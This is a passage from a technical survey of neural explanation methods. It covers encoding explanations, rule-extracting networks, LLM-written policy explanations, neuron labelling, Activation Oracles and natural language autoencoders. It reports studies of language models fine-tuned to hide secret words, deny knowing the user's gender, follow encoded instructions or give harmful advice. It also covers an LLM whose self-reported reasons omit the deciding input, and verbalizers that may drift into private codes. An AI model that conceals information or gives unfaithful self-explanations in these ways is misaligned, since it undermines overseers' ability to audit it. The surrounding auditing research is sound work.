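EVAL-X does not always expose this omission. On the first data set, L2X showed the eleventh feature for only 24% of inputs, but its accuracy was 67.1% with its own predictor and 68.4% with EVAL-X, so a tester looking for a drop in accuracy would not have found one.

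### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide a definition that covers both kinds of misleading selection. An explanation is *encoding* if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(output | values shown, selector chose to show them) ≠ P(output | values shown)

In the original loan example, the probability of approval given only "collateral: yes" is 1/2. Knowing that the selector *chose* to show collateral raises it to 1. At the bank with two types of loan, if all combinations are equally common, the probability rises from 3/4 to 1. An explanation that always shows the same features cannot encode anything in its choice of features.

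Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give an encoding explanation a perfect score. Removing the collateral entry from a secured loan leaves only the loan type and the record, which carry no information about the decision. A network retrained on these two entries does no better than chance, so ROAR scores collateral as a complete explanation.

EVAL-X does better, but only if the selector may show enough features. An explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. At the bank with two loan types, that explanation shows both the loan type and the entry that decides the case, which reduces the surprise to zero. If the selector may show only one entry, showing the deciding entry scores best, even though it hides the loan type. It leaves 0.42 bits of surprise, compared with 0.81 for always showing collateral and 1 for always showing the loan type.

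REAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues built four-patch pictures in which the color of one side determined which of two animal photographs gave the label, "cat" or "dog". When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it chose the deciding photograph for every picture and never the color. Training the predictor separately did not prevent encoding when the limit was too low to allow a complete explanation.

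Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − *α* × ENCODE-METER

Here EVAL-X is the average log-probability of the output given the values shown, so higher is better. ENCODE-METER measures how much information about the output the selector's choice adds to those values, and it is zero only if the explanation does not encode. With a large enough *α*, an encoding explanation has a lower STRIPE-X score than a guess based only on how common each output is. Puli and colleagues used *α* = 20. In the animal pictures, that guess scores −0.69. Showing only the deciding photograph scored −0.41 on EVAL-X but −0.87 on STRIPE-X. Always showing the same photograph scored −0.61 on both.

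STRIPE-X is more useful for flagging suspect explanations than for ranking explanations. At the bank with two loan types, the score is about −6.6 bits for showing the deciding entry and −1 bit for always showing the loan type. The second explanation hides nothing about how the selector chose it, but an applicant can't learn anything about her chances from it alone. ENCODE-METER also requires trained networks to estimate the probabilities, and a large *α* magnifies their errors, so a harmless explanation can be flagged.

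Encoding also occurs when a language model selects the words. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to read short reviews, judge the film, and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

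### Later remedies

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves that joint training can hide a feature whenever the model depends only on which range the feature's value falls in. If a model treats all applicants under 30 alike, the selector can hide their ages, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "under 30". A feature that divides the inputs into two equal groups can therefore disappear from half of the explanations without making the predictions worse. In the paper's experiments with such a feature, INVASE found it for about 51% of inputs, L2X for about 58% and REAL-X for all of them.

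Their method, also called Hide&Seek, trains both networks together and replaces each hidden value with one drawn at random from the data instead of leaving a blank, so the predictor can't easily tell which values are real. This fully prevents leaks only if the replacements fit the values still shown. An impossible combination, like the homeowners without collateral that TREPAN generated, would reveal the replacement. Hide&Seek ignores these connections between features when it picks replacements, but it still found the deciding feature more than 99.4% of the time when all the features were strongly correlated.

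Ellinson and colleagues also used records of 30,000 credit card customers, with artificial labels so that they knew the relevant features. The score below combines how many relevant features a method found with how many of its selections were relevant (100 is perfect). In these three tasks, the customer's age determined which other features mattered:

| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
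| 1 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| 2 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| 3 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

REAL-X did worse than INVASE on two of the three, even though its training is meant to prevent encoding. One likely reason is that its predictor must learn to handle every possible set of features, which is hard with many features. Hide&Seek did worse than INVASE on a task without a deciding feature, scoring 67 to INVASE's 100.

Explainers that select passages of text have a related problem. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a beer review for which the selected "reason" for a positive rating was a full stop. If the selector passes on full stops only from positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat them as a sign of a positive rating. To fix this, the paper adds a third network, an attacker, which searches each review for a passage that makes the predictor give the wrong answer.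 Negative reviews also contain full stops, so the attacker can find one, and the predictor then learns to treat full stops as uninformative.

Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on passages chosen without regard to the label. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same passages. They take this as evidence that selecting passages creates false clues. However, the high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so much of it may have been memorization.

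FastSHAP's explainer and surrogate cannot learn a shared code for the label, because the surrogate is trained on inputs with features hidden at random. But *Don't be fooled* (2023) identifies another way the label can leak into explanations, which affects methods that explain one chosen class, including FastSHAP, SHAP and GradCAM. When the tester chooses the *true* label, the method may hide features that support other labels. The remaining features can then predict the true label better than the full input does, which makes the explanation appear more informative than it is.

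### Wrong scores for individual inputs

An amortized explainer can also be honestly trained and accurate on average but wrong about a particular input. Its scores have the same format whether they are right or wrong, so the user gets no warning. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. The amortized explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

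They propose two ways to predict which explanations will be poor:

- **Disagreement among explainers.** The builder trains the explainer several times from different random starting points (20 times in the experiments). If the copies give an input very different scores, its explanation is probably unreliable.
- **Predicted error.** The builder compares the explainer's scores with those of a slower sampling method on the training inputs, then trains another network to predict the squared difference for new inputs.

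Neither the 20 copies nor the error predictor is certain to catch an error. The copies may all make the same mistake, and the predictor is trained on sampled scores, which are inexact.

The user decides what share of inputs should keep their fast explanations. For the rest, the method runs the slower sampling method and mixes the results:

repaired scores = *λ* × fast scores + (1 − *λ*) × sampled scores

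Suppose the fast explainer gives the loan applicant's income a score of 0.5 and the sampling method gives it 0.8. With *λ* = ½, the repaired score is 0.65, which is closer than either to the correct 2/3. The method groups inputs with similar predicted reliability and, for each group, uses the *λ* that worked best on a set of calibration examples.

The repairs can require a lot of computation. For text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues sampled 12 random orders of adding features, which takes 12*d* + 1 runs of the target model for *d* features. A 100-word text, with each word counted as one feature, needs 1,201 runs. Repairing 20% of such texts takes about 240 runs per text, averaged over all the texts, while the fast explainer alone takes none.

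They tested the method on two sets of tables and two sets of text, measuring squared error against Shapley values from a much longer calculation:

| Task | Average error, all inputs | Average error, half predicted to be most reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
| Sharing of news articles | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

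On the two text tasks, the error predictor chose reliable explanations almost as well as someone who knew the true errors could have. Much safer explanations could be found for census records and toxic text, but the improvement for news articles was small.

Mixing the sampled scores with the fast ones also worked better than replacing the fast ones. On two of the four tasks, the sampled scores were worse than the fast ones, so replacement increased the error, but mixing still reduced it. Repairing 20% of the Yelp explanations improved the worst cases so much that the worst 4% then ranked the words more accurately than the worst 10% had before.

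As before, these errors measure only the distance from the Shapley values. The experiments did not include images.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is accurate from one or two features that seem irrelevant | The selection encodes the output | Measure accuracy with EVAL-X, trained on the target model's outputs |
| The selected features change from input to input, but no explanation shows why | The selector hides a feature that decides which others matter | Allow more features, estimate ENCODE-METER, or plant such a feature and see whether the explainer finds it |
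| The selected features predict the output better than the full input does | The explanation leaks the label, or the evaluating network is inaccurate | Explain the predicted class instead of the true one, and test the evaluating network on full inputs |
| Retraining from another random start changes the scores for an input | The explainer is unreliable for that input, or joint training has produced a different code | Run a slow method on that input, and use EVAL-X if the explainer was trained jointly |
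| The average error is low, but some explanations look strange | Large errors on a few inputs | Compare the least reliable explanations with slow ones and report the worst cases separately |

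## Networks that write rules, and language models that put rules into words

Neural explainers can produce rules as well as feature scores, and rules are easier to test. Some networks take the target model's weights as input and output a decision tree or a formula. Language models can take a tree extracted from the target model and describe part of it in ordinary sentences.

### From weights to a formula

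TREPAN and similar tools need realistic inputs to try on the target model, usually taken from its training data. A bank or hospital may be unable to release that data for privacy reasons. An *interpretation network*, or I-Net, does not need it. It takes the target model's weights and biases as input and outputs a rule in a fixed numerical format.

An early version called xRAI learned from small networks with known functions:

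1. Choose a formula at random.
2. Train a small network to compute it.
3. Save the network's weights as an input and the formula as the right answer.
4. Repeat this tens of thousands of times, then train the I-Net to turn weights into formulas.

For formulas with yes/no inputs, the I-Net has one output for each row of the truth table. The correct output for the loan model, with the rows in the same order as before, would be (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). In tests, xRAI recovered every formula with four or five inputs, and it got 88% of the rows right for formulas with six. It could not have memorized the five-input formulas, because there are more than four billion of them and it trained on fewer than 40,000. But the number of outputs doubles with each extra input, so this format is practical only for models with few features.

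xRAI also has a problem with faithfulness. Its training rewards it for the formula that the small network was supposed to learn, even if the network learned something slightly different. In the experiments, its formulas were closer to the intended functions than the networks themselves were. This is useful to someone who wants to recover the intended function, but not to someone who wants to know what the network does. Suppose the bank trained its model to follow I ∧ (C ∨ N), but the model wrongly refuses applicants who have a steady income and a clean record but no collateral. An explainer trained like xRAI would tend to output the intended rule and hide the mistake.

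### Trees for networks trained on real data

In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) instead compare the I-Net's output with the small network's predictions. Their I-Nets output decision trees and learn from artificial data sets designed to look more like real ones. For each feature, the procedure that generates these data sets picks one of five common probability distributions and draws values from two versions of it with different parameters. It assigns half the records to each class and discards data sets whose classes are too easy to separate.

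A small network is then trained on each data set. The I-Net takes that network's weights as input and outputs a tree, and the loss measures how much the tree's predictions differ from the network's on the same data set. Marton and colleagues can calculate this loss because they created the data. Once trained, the I-Net needs only the weights of the network it explains.

The I-Net's output describes a decision tree of fixed depth. For each test in the tree, the I-Net outputs a score and a threshold for every feature, and the test uses the feature with the highest score. For each leaf, it outputs the probability of the second class. The loan model has three features, and a two-level tree has three tests and four leaves, so the I-Net needs 3 × (3 + 3) + 4 = 22 outputs. A two-level tree could match the loan model on at most seven of the eight kinds of applicant, because an exact match requires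 a third level.

Marton and colleagues also trained I-Nets to output soft decision trees, in which every test weighs all the features together. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), which used such trees to imitate networks, describes the tree as copying the network's input-output function but working "in a completely different way". This is also true of any tree from an I-Net. The I-Net has white-box access to the network, but its training only compares the tree's answers with the network's, so it isn't rewarded for showing that the pairing network has a hidden unit for "income together with collateral".

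To test the I-Nets, Marton and colleagues trained target networks on eight real data sets, mostly from banking and medicine. For comparison, they distilled trees from each network's answers to 10,000 randomly generated inputs. The table gives the average fidelity on real test data:

| Source of the tree | Ordinary trees | Soft trees |
|---|---|---|
| I-Net | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Random inputs, varied distributions | 73.2% | 76.1% |
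| Random inputs, uniform distribution | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Random inputs, normal distribution | 59.7% | 51.3% |

With ordinary trees, the I-Net was best on six of the eight data sets. On the heart disease data, it reached 73.3%, while a tree distilled using uniform random inputs reached 85.7%. The comparison leaves out trees distilled from the real training data, so it gives no reason to use an I-Net when that data is available.

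One of the target networks predicted whether credit card customers in Taiwan would default. A tree distilled from random inputs agreed with this network on 82.7% of the made-up customers but on only 25.3% of the real ones. The tree first tested whether a certain past payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of six of the 30,000 real customers. Someone without the real data would have seen only the 82.7% and thought the tree matched the network well.

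The I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 75.8% on the same task, barely better than the roughly 74.7% that always predicting "no default" would achieve. The bad tree predicted "default" for all but seven of the real customers and agreed with the network about a quarter of the time, so the network must have predicted "no default" for about three quarters of them.

An I-Net's fidelity also depends heavily on how well its artificial training networks resemble the target model. When Marton and colleagues used their older method of generating data, average fidelity for ordinary trees fell from 86.2% to 50.7%. A user with no real data cannot measure fidelity and so would not notice such a drop. A few hundred realistic records would be enough for a rough check, even without the correct answers.

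The method is also less convenient than a tool that only queries the model. An I-Net takes a fixed-length list of weights, so a target model with a different number of features or hidden units needs a new I-Net, trained on a new collection of small networks.

### Retelling a decision tree in words

A deep tree may be faithful but tedious to read. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to turn the relevant part of a tree into a short explanation. Their method explains a policy's actions in three steps:

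1. Train a decision tree to imitate the policy. As in VIPER, the training data include situations that the tree gets into by its own actions.
2. To explain an action, follow the tree from the top to the leaf for the current situation, and list the conditions along this path in words.
3. Give a language model the path and the action, together with a description of the environment, instructions for interpreting the path, and three worked examples written by an expert.

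Most of the tests used a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer removes rubble, and a medic rescues victims who may be under it. In one worked example, the path through the tree lists 32 conditions, most of them as uninformative as "engineer is not in room (3, 3)". The expert's explanation uses only one of them, that room (2, 2) contains rubble, and suggests that the engineer is heading there to clear it. The language model also has to choose which conditions to use, but the tree doesn't state the engineer's goal, which could settle the choice.

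Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies by hand, so they knew the correct explanations in advance, as in the tests with planted causes. An agent with the "rescue" policy dealt with rubble and victims as soon as it found them, while one with the "search" policy explored every room first. Under a third policy, the agent followed a fixed route and ignored everything else. The design's weakness is that handwritten policies are probably easier for a tree to imitate than trained networks are.

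In one comparison, the language model received examples of the agent's past behavior instead of the path, and in another it received only the current situation. The most revealing cases were ambiguous moves that fitted both the rescue and the search policy. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanation identified the correct policy, according to an expert who checked the explanations by hand:

| Agent's policy | With the tree path | With examples of behavior | With the situation only |
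|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous moves | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous moves | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 explained the agent's actions as attempts to rescue people, which is what most readers of the task description would assume. These explanations were good when the agent was following the rescue policy and wrong otherwise. The path provided evidence against that assumption, such as a list of conditions that were all about unexplored rooms.

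The path helped less with details. For ambiguous moves under the search policy, the explanations correctly named the agent's specific goal only 35% of the time. Each of these percentages comes from a small sample, about 20 explanations in the search and rescue conditions.

A language model can also add a *confabulation*, a fluent claim that its source does not support. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports rates of false statements, which it calls hallucinations. Across seven combinations of policy and situation, the rate was between 0% and 15% with the tree path and between 12% and 60% with only the situation. Examples of past behavior did not reliably lower the rate, and with the fixed route the rate with them was 57%. GPT-4 seems to have made more cautious claims when it had little information about the agent.

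Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4 use its explanations to predict the agent's next action. Predictions based on the tree path were correct 80% to 95% of the time in most conditions. Only 40% were correct when the agent was about to finish something under the rescue policy, because the path contained little about what would come next. On the fixed route, GPT-4 predicted about 60% to 65% of the next actions correctly from examples of past behavior, although its explanations almost never identified the policy. GPT-4 detected that the agent kept moving north and south but gave the wrong reason. Accurate predictions of the next action are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

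### What people made of the explanations

In the 2025 study, 29 participants, mostly students, watched an agent and predicted its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They did significantly better with explanations based on the tree path than with no explanation, explanations based on examples of behavior, or a plain printout of the path. The main text and the appendix match the odds ratios to these comparisons differently, so the size of each advantage is unclear. The study found no significant difference between the tree-path explanations and those written by a human expert, but the participants' results differed in only 16 pairs, too few to show that the two were equally good.

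Participants' preferences were a poor guide to accuracy. They did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on examples of behavior, even though the path-based ones helped them predict much better. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it equally good or better, because it could have been true of another agent. The 40 participants in *Understanding Your Agent* did not prefer the human expert's explanations, but those in the later study did.

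Participants also marked statements they thought were false. Zhang and colleagues found no significant association between these marks and which statements were false, and concluded that people cannot reliably detect false statements. The estimate is very imprecise, so it does not rule out a moderate ability to detect errors, but it does not support relying on users to catch them.

### Two places where errors enter

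The finished explanation can be wrong because the tree does not match the target model or because the text does not match the tree. Suppose the small loan tree, which tests income and then collateral, refuses applicants who have a steady income but no collateral. The tree does not match the target model if the model approves these applicants, and the text does not match the tree if it describes them as approved.

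The tree then gets only one applicant wrong, a woman with a steady income and a clean record but no collateral, whom the model approves. If a language model received the path "steady income, no collateral" and the decision "approved", it might write, "Approved, because her steady income made up for the lack of collateral." This sounds reasonable but is false, because the model refuses applicants with only a steady income. Her clean record secured the loan, and the tree never tests for that.

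Zhang and colleagues prevent this error by generating an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. In the search-and-rescue tests, the two agreed 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent and its policy. Agreement was lower in the other two environments, at 78% for the game Pacman and 75% for BabyAI, in which an agent must find an object in a grid. About a quarter of the decisions in those two environments would get no explanation, and these may include the unusual ones that users most want explained.

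The tree can also choose the same action as the model but give the wrong reason. For example, both might refuse an applicant who has a steady income, no collateral and a past default. Because they agree, she gets the explanation "Refused, because she has no collateral." She would naturally conclude that everyone without collateral is refused, but the model would have approved her if she had never defaulted. The mistake comes from the tree, which the text describes accurately.

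The second kind of error can occur even when the tree is right. Suppose an applicant has a steady income, collateral and a past default. The model and the tree both approve her, and the tree's path is "steady income, collateral". The language model might write, "Approved, because she has a steady income, collateral and a good repayment history." The addition is plausible because lenders usually care about repayment, but nothing in the path supports it, and it is false because she has defaulted before.

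The instructions to the language model make such errors more likely, because they present the tree's conditions as the agent's own. In one prompt, "the agent chooses to look at a subset of features", and those features are the conditions on the path. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, describes the tree more carefully as "only an approximation" of the agent's reasoning. But its prompt also suggests that information missing from the path may be unimportant to the agent. An applicant who asked whether her clean record had mattered could therefore be told that it probably had not, just because the tree was too small to test it.

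The two errors need separate checks. The tester can measure the tree's fidelity on new inputs, especially those near the line between approval and refusal, and can compare each claim in the text with the conditions on the path. The second check is possible because the path is readable, an advantage over asking a language model to explain the target model directly. A cautious builder would show the path next to the text so that users can compare them too.

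In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanation may not match the policy's actual decision process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, as people's rough theories about their pets' behavior are. This standard is fair for someone who works alongside a robot and needs to anticipate its next move, but too low for a refused applicant who needs to know what the decision really depended on.

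### Explanations that users can edit

A language model could also write the surrogate as a short program, such as "approve if income and (collateral or clean record)". A tester could run the program on new applicants and measure its fidelity, as with a tree. When the program and the target model disagreed, the tester could give the language model that case and ask it to correct the program. Readers who can follow the program would not need a separate explanation in words, which could misstate the rule.

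*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system that distills a network into a decision tree and lets users edit its rules. CoExplain converts the edited tree into an equivalent neural network. Further training can then adjust the thresholds or, if the user wants, reorganize the tree. In a study with 43 participants, people who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. Those who also had CoExplain's automatic improvements needed fewer edits and less time.

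Editing can make the tree and the network match, but it does so by changing the network. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that fitted their own ideas over more accurate suggested rules. One rejected the suggested rules because they "didn't really... make sense" to him. A bank that let its staff edit the loan tree this way would get a new model with a readable rule, but it could not use that rule to explain a refusal from the old model the month before.

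## Training a language model to describe internal activations

An activation verbalizer has access to the target model's internal activations, which are needed to tell the counting network from the pairing network. But it is hard to train because no existing dataset pairs activations with correct descriptions. Researchers first trained verbalizers on descriptions written by people, and later on questions with known answers. The newest method trains a second network to rebuild each activation from its description.

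### Bird descriptions and neuron labels

In *InterpNET*, Barratt (2017) trained a text generator on the activations of a bird classifier. The data set had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and each photograph had ten human descriptions of features such as a white belly or a brown back. Barratt trained the classifier first, then kept it fixed while training the generator to produce similar descriptions from the outputs of all the classifier's layers.

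Barratt measured the results with METEOR, which scores similarity to human-written text. For a classifier with two hidden layers, the descriptions scored 37.9, compared with 32.2 for a generator that received only the image features. Barratt considered this substantial evidence that the activations contain the classifier's reasoning. However, a generator that received only the classifier's final probabilities scored 35.0, so about half of the improvement could have come from knowing the likely species. METEOR also measures how plausible the descriptions are, not how faithful they are to the classifier.

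Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found a way to grade descriptions without human examples. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons, or single units, of an older language model, GPT-2. The Decoder summarizes the three steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's output at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
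2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 uses the explanation to predict the neuron's outputs.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predicted outputs with the real ones.

This resembles counterfactual simulatability, except that the observer predicts one neuron's output instead of the model's answer. In the pairing network, the first hidden unit is on for the two kinds of applicant who have both income and collateral. An observer given the label "income together with collateral" would predict the unit's output perfectly. With the label "approved applicants", the observer would be wrong about only one of the eight kinds, and the predictions would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the real outputs. A label can therefore score fairly high even if it misses what the unit computes.

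Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels. The labels describe only which text activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects later computation. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the highest-confidence labels.

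Single neurons are often hard to label because each takes part in many patterns. Researchers therefore often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a feature and ideally represents one concept. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone, with no example texts.

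### Asking questions about an activation

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, much as other researchers train models to answer questions about images. To obtain questions with known answers, they gave the target model an instruction, such as "Talk like a pirate", and recorded its activations during a conversation. A language model that could see the instruction then answered questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples, the recorded activations came only from the conversation, not the instruction, so the fine-tuned model had to infer the instruction from its effect on those activations.

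Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on much more varied data. An *Activation Oracle* starts as a copy of the target model, so both use vectors of the same length. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations come from, followed by one placeholder token for each activation and then a question. After the oracle's second layer has processed the prompt, the program adds each activation to the vector at its placeholder:

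*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *v* is the target model's activation, *h* is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The formula scales *v* to the length of *h*, keeping its direction, and adds the result to *h*. Suppose *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 1), the pairing network's activation for an applicant with income and a clean record but no collateral. The oracle continues with (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9).

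Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes, including vectors made by subtracting one activation from another. Karvonen and colleagues add *v* to *h* because replacing *h* with *v*, as in *LatentQA*, caused trouble during training. The vectors at the placeholders grew to 100,000 times their normal length by the layer where *v* replaced *h*.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

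| Kind of example | Number | What the oracle must do | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Produce the words just before or after the recorded tokens | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer a yes/no question, such as whether a review is positive | Seven labeled data sets |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer an open question about the assistant's behavior | A model that has seen the instruction |

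Context prediction needs no labels, so almost any text can supply examples. To test whether it helps, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one trained on all three kinds of examples did better on most tests than the one trained without context prediction, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

Training takes little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. It took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a target model with 8 billion weights and 90 processor-hours for one with 70 billion.

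### Four tests with hidden secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on target models that had been trained, using other researchers' methods, to hide something. The prompts did not state the secrets openly, and the oracles had learned only from the models as they were before this fine-tuning.

- **A secret word.** Each of 20 models gave hints about a word such as "moon" but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.
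- **The user's gender.** The models had learned during training that the user was male, or that she was female, but denied knowing. The oracle was right 97% of the time.
- **An encoded instruction.** The model followed an instruction hidden in its prompt in coded form, but would not reveal it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals.
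- **Harmful fine-tuning.** Six models had learned to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on a request for a harmless joke. An auditing program that used its answers scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method.

Anthropic, where several of Karvonen's colleagues work, notes that prompting did better than the oracle on the encoded instructions. The prompts tricked the model into revealing its secret, which required no access to its activations.

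The tie on the fourth task is weak evidence about which method is better. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject of the fine-tuning, and higher scores require detecting that something is wrong with the model. Five of the six models gave almost no harmful answers outside their subject, so there was little for either method to detect. Still, the earlier method had to be tuned for this task, while the oracle needed only one general question.

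The oracle's performance also depended on which activations it received. For the secret word, it did better with only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn than with activations from the whole prompt. For the other two secrets, the whole prompt worked better than a single token. Someone investigating an unknown model would not have the right answers to check against, so they could not find the best choice by trial and error.

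In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then recorded activations from a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favorite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the open models. The fine-tuned open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly. The oracles recovered some knowledge that was not in the prompt, but missed most of it.

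A follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on text the target model had written and reported modest improvements. Another paper found the released oracles hard to use on safety-relevant tasks.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, which restricts what it can learn about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two language models together. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to output the original activation. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. Training tries to minimize the squared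 error

loss = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description and AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. The results are usually reported as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The pairing network is small enough to work through by hand. Over the eight kinds of applicant, its hidden layer is (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0, 0) five times. The average is (¼, ¼), and the average squared distance from it is 3/8. Suppose the descriptions contain only the decision. The best reconstruction for an approved applicant is then (⅔, ⅔), and for a refused one it is (0, 0). The loss is 1/6, so the variance explained is 1 − (1/6)/(3/8) = 5/9, or about 0.56. The table compares this with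 other possible descriptions:

| Content of the descriptions | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The same sentence for everyone | 0 |
| The decision | 0.56 |
| Which hidden units are on | 1 |
| The applicant's income, collateral and record | 1 |
| A different color name for each activation | 1 |

Only the third kind of description explains the hidden layer to a reader. The fourth repeats the input, from which a good reconstructor can calculate the activation, and the fifth is a private code. The loss is the same for all three, so this objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation.

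Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on a warm start to keep the descriptions readable. Before the main training, they cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the target model's activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as the variance explained rose.

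After the warm start, training repeats these steps:

1. Record a batch of activations from the target model as it reads ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of them. For the openly available models, it writes several for each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description, and measure the squared error.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer's better descriptions more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.
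5. Adjust the reconstructor's weights slightly to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, just as they cannot pass through INVASE's random draws. The reward is the negative squared error, which can favor a vague description over a true one. For the loan applicant whose activation is (1, 1), if the reconstructor maps "income with collateral" to (1, 0), the error is 1. It maps "approved" to (⅔, ⅔), with an error of 2/9. "Approved" therefore earns the higher reward, even though "income with collateral" names something the network computes.

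The main training raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by about the same amount.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew some of the information that an activation should contain. They trained autoencoders for three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and performance improved during training. Some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability came from the warm start. These tests compare stages of training, so they don't show that the method is better than alternatives. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all of them.

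The descriptions mostly agreed with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations. Writing quality declined steadily, which makes sense because the reward does not measure it.

The researchers looked for private codes by changing the wording of the descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small losses, which did not grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences caused larger losses, but it also removed information. The results are good evidence against codes based on word choice or order, but weaker evidence against a code based on content. For example, if the verbalizer mentioned a white jacket whenever some unrelated quantity was high, the French translation would still mention the jacket.

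Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a similar method, developed independently for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The reconstructed activations could be used to pick out the original from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, and compared the descriptions with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The probes did better on all six tasks. Using the last token's activation, they classified the sentiment of a text correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the description.

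On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the description contained the answer's first digit 52% of the time and never the exact answer. A probe found the first digit every time, so the activation contained that digit even when the verbalizer left it out. Someone who already knows what to look for is therefore likely to do better with a probe.

### Editing a description to change the model's behavior

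An accurate description of an activation can still give the wrong reason for a decision, as in the earlier example of the applicant's postcode. Researchers can check whether the model uses the information described by editing the description, converting the edit into a change in the activation, and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

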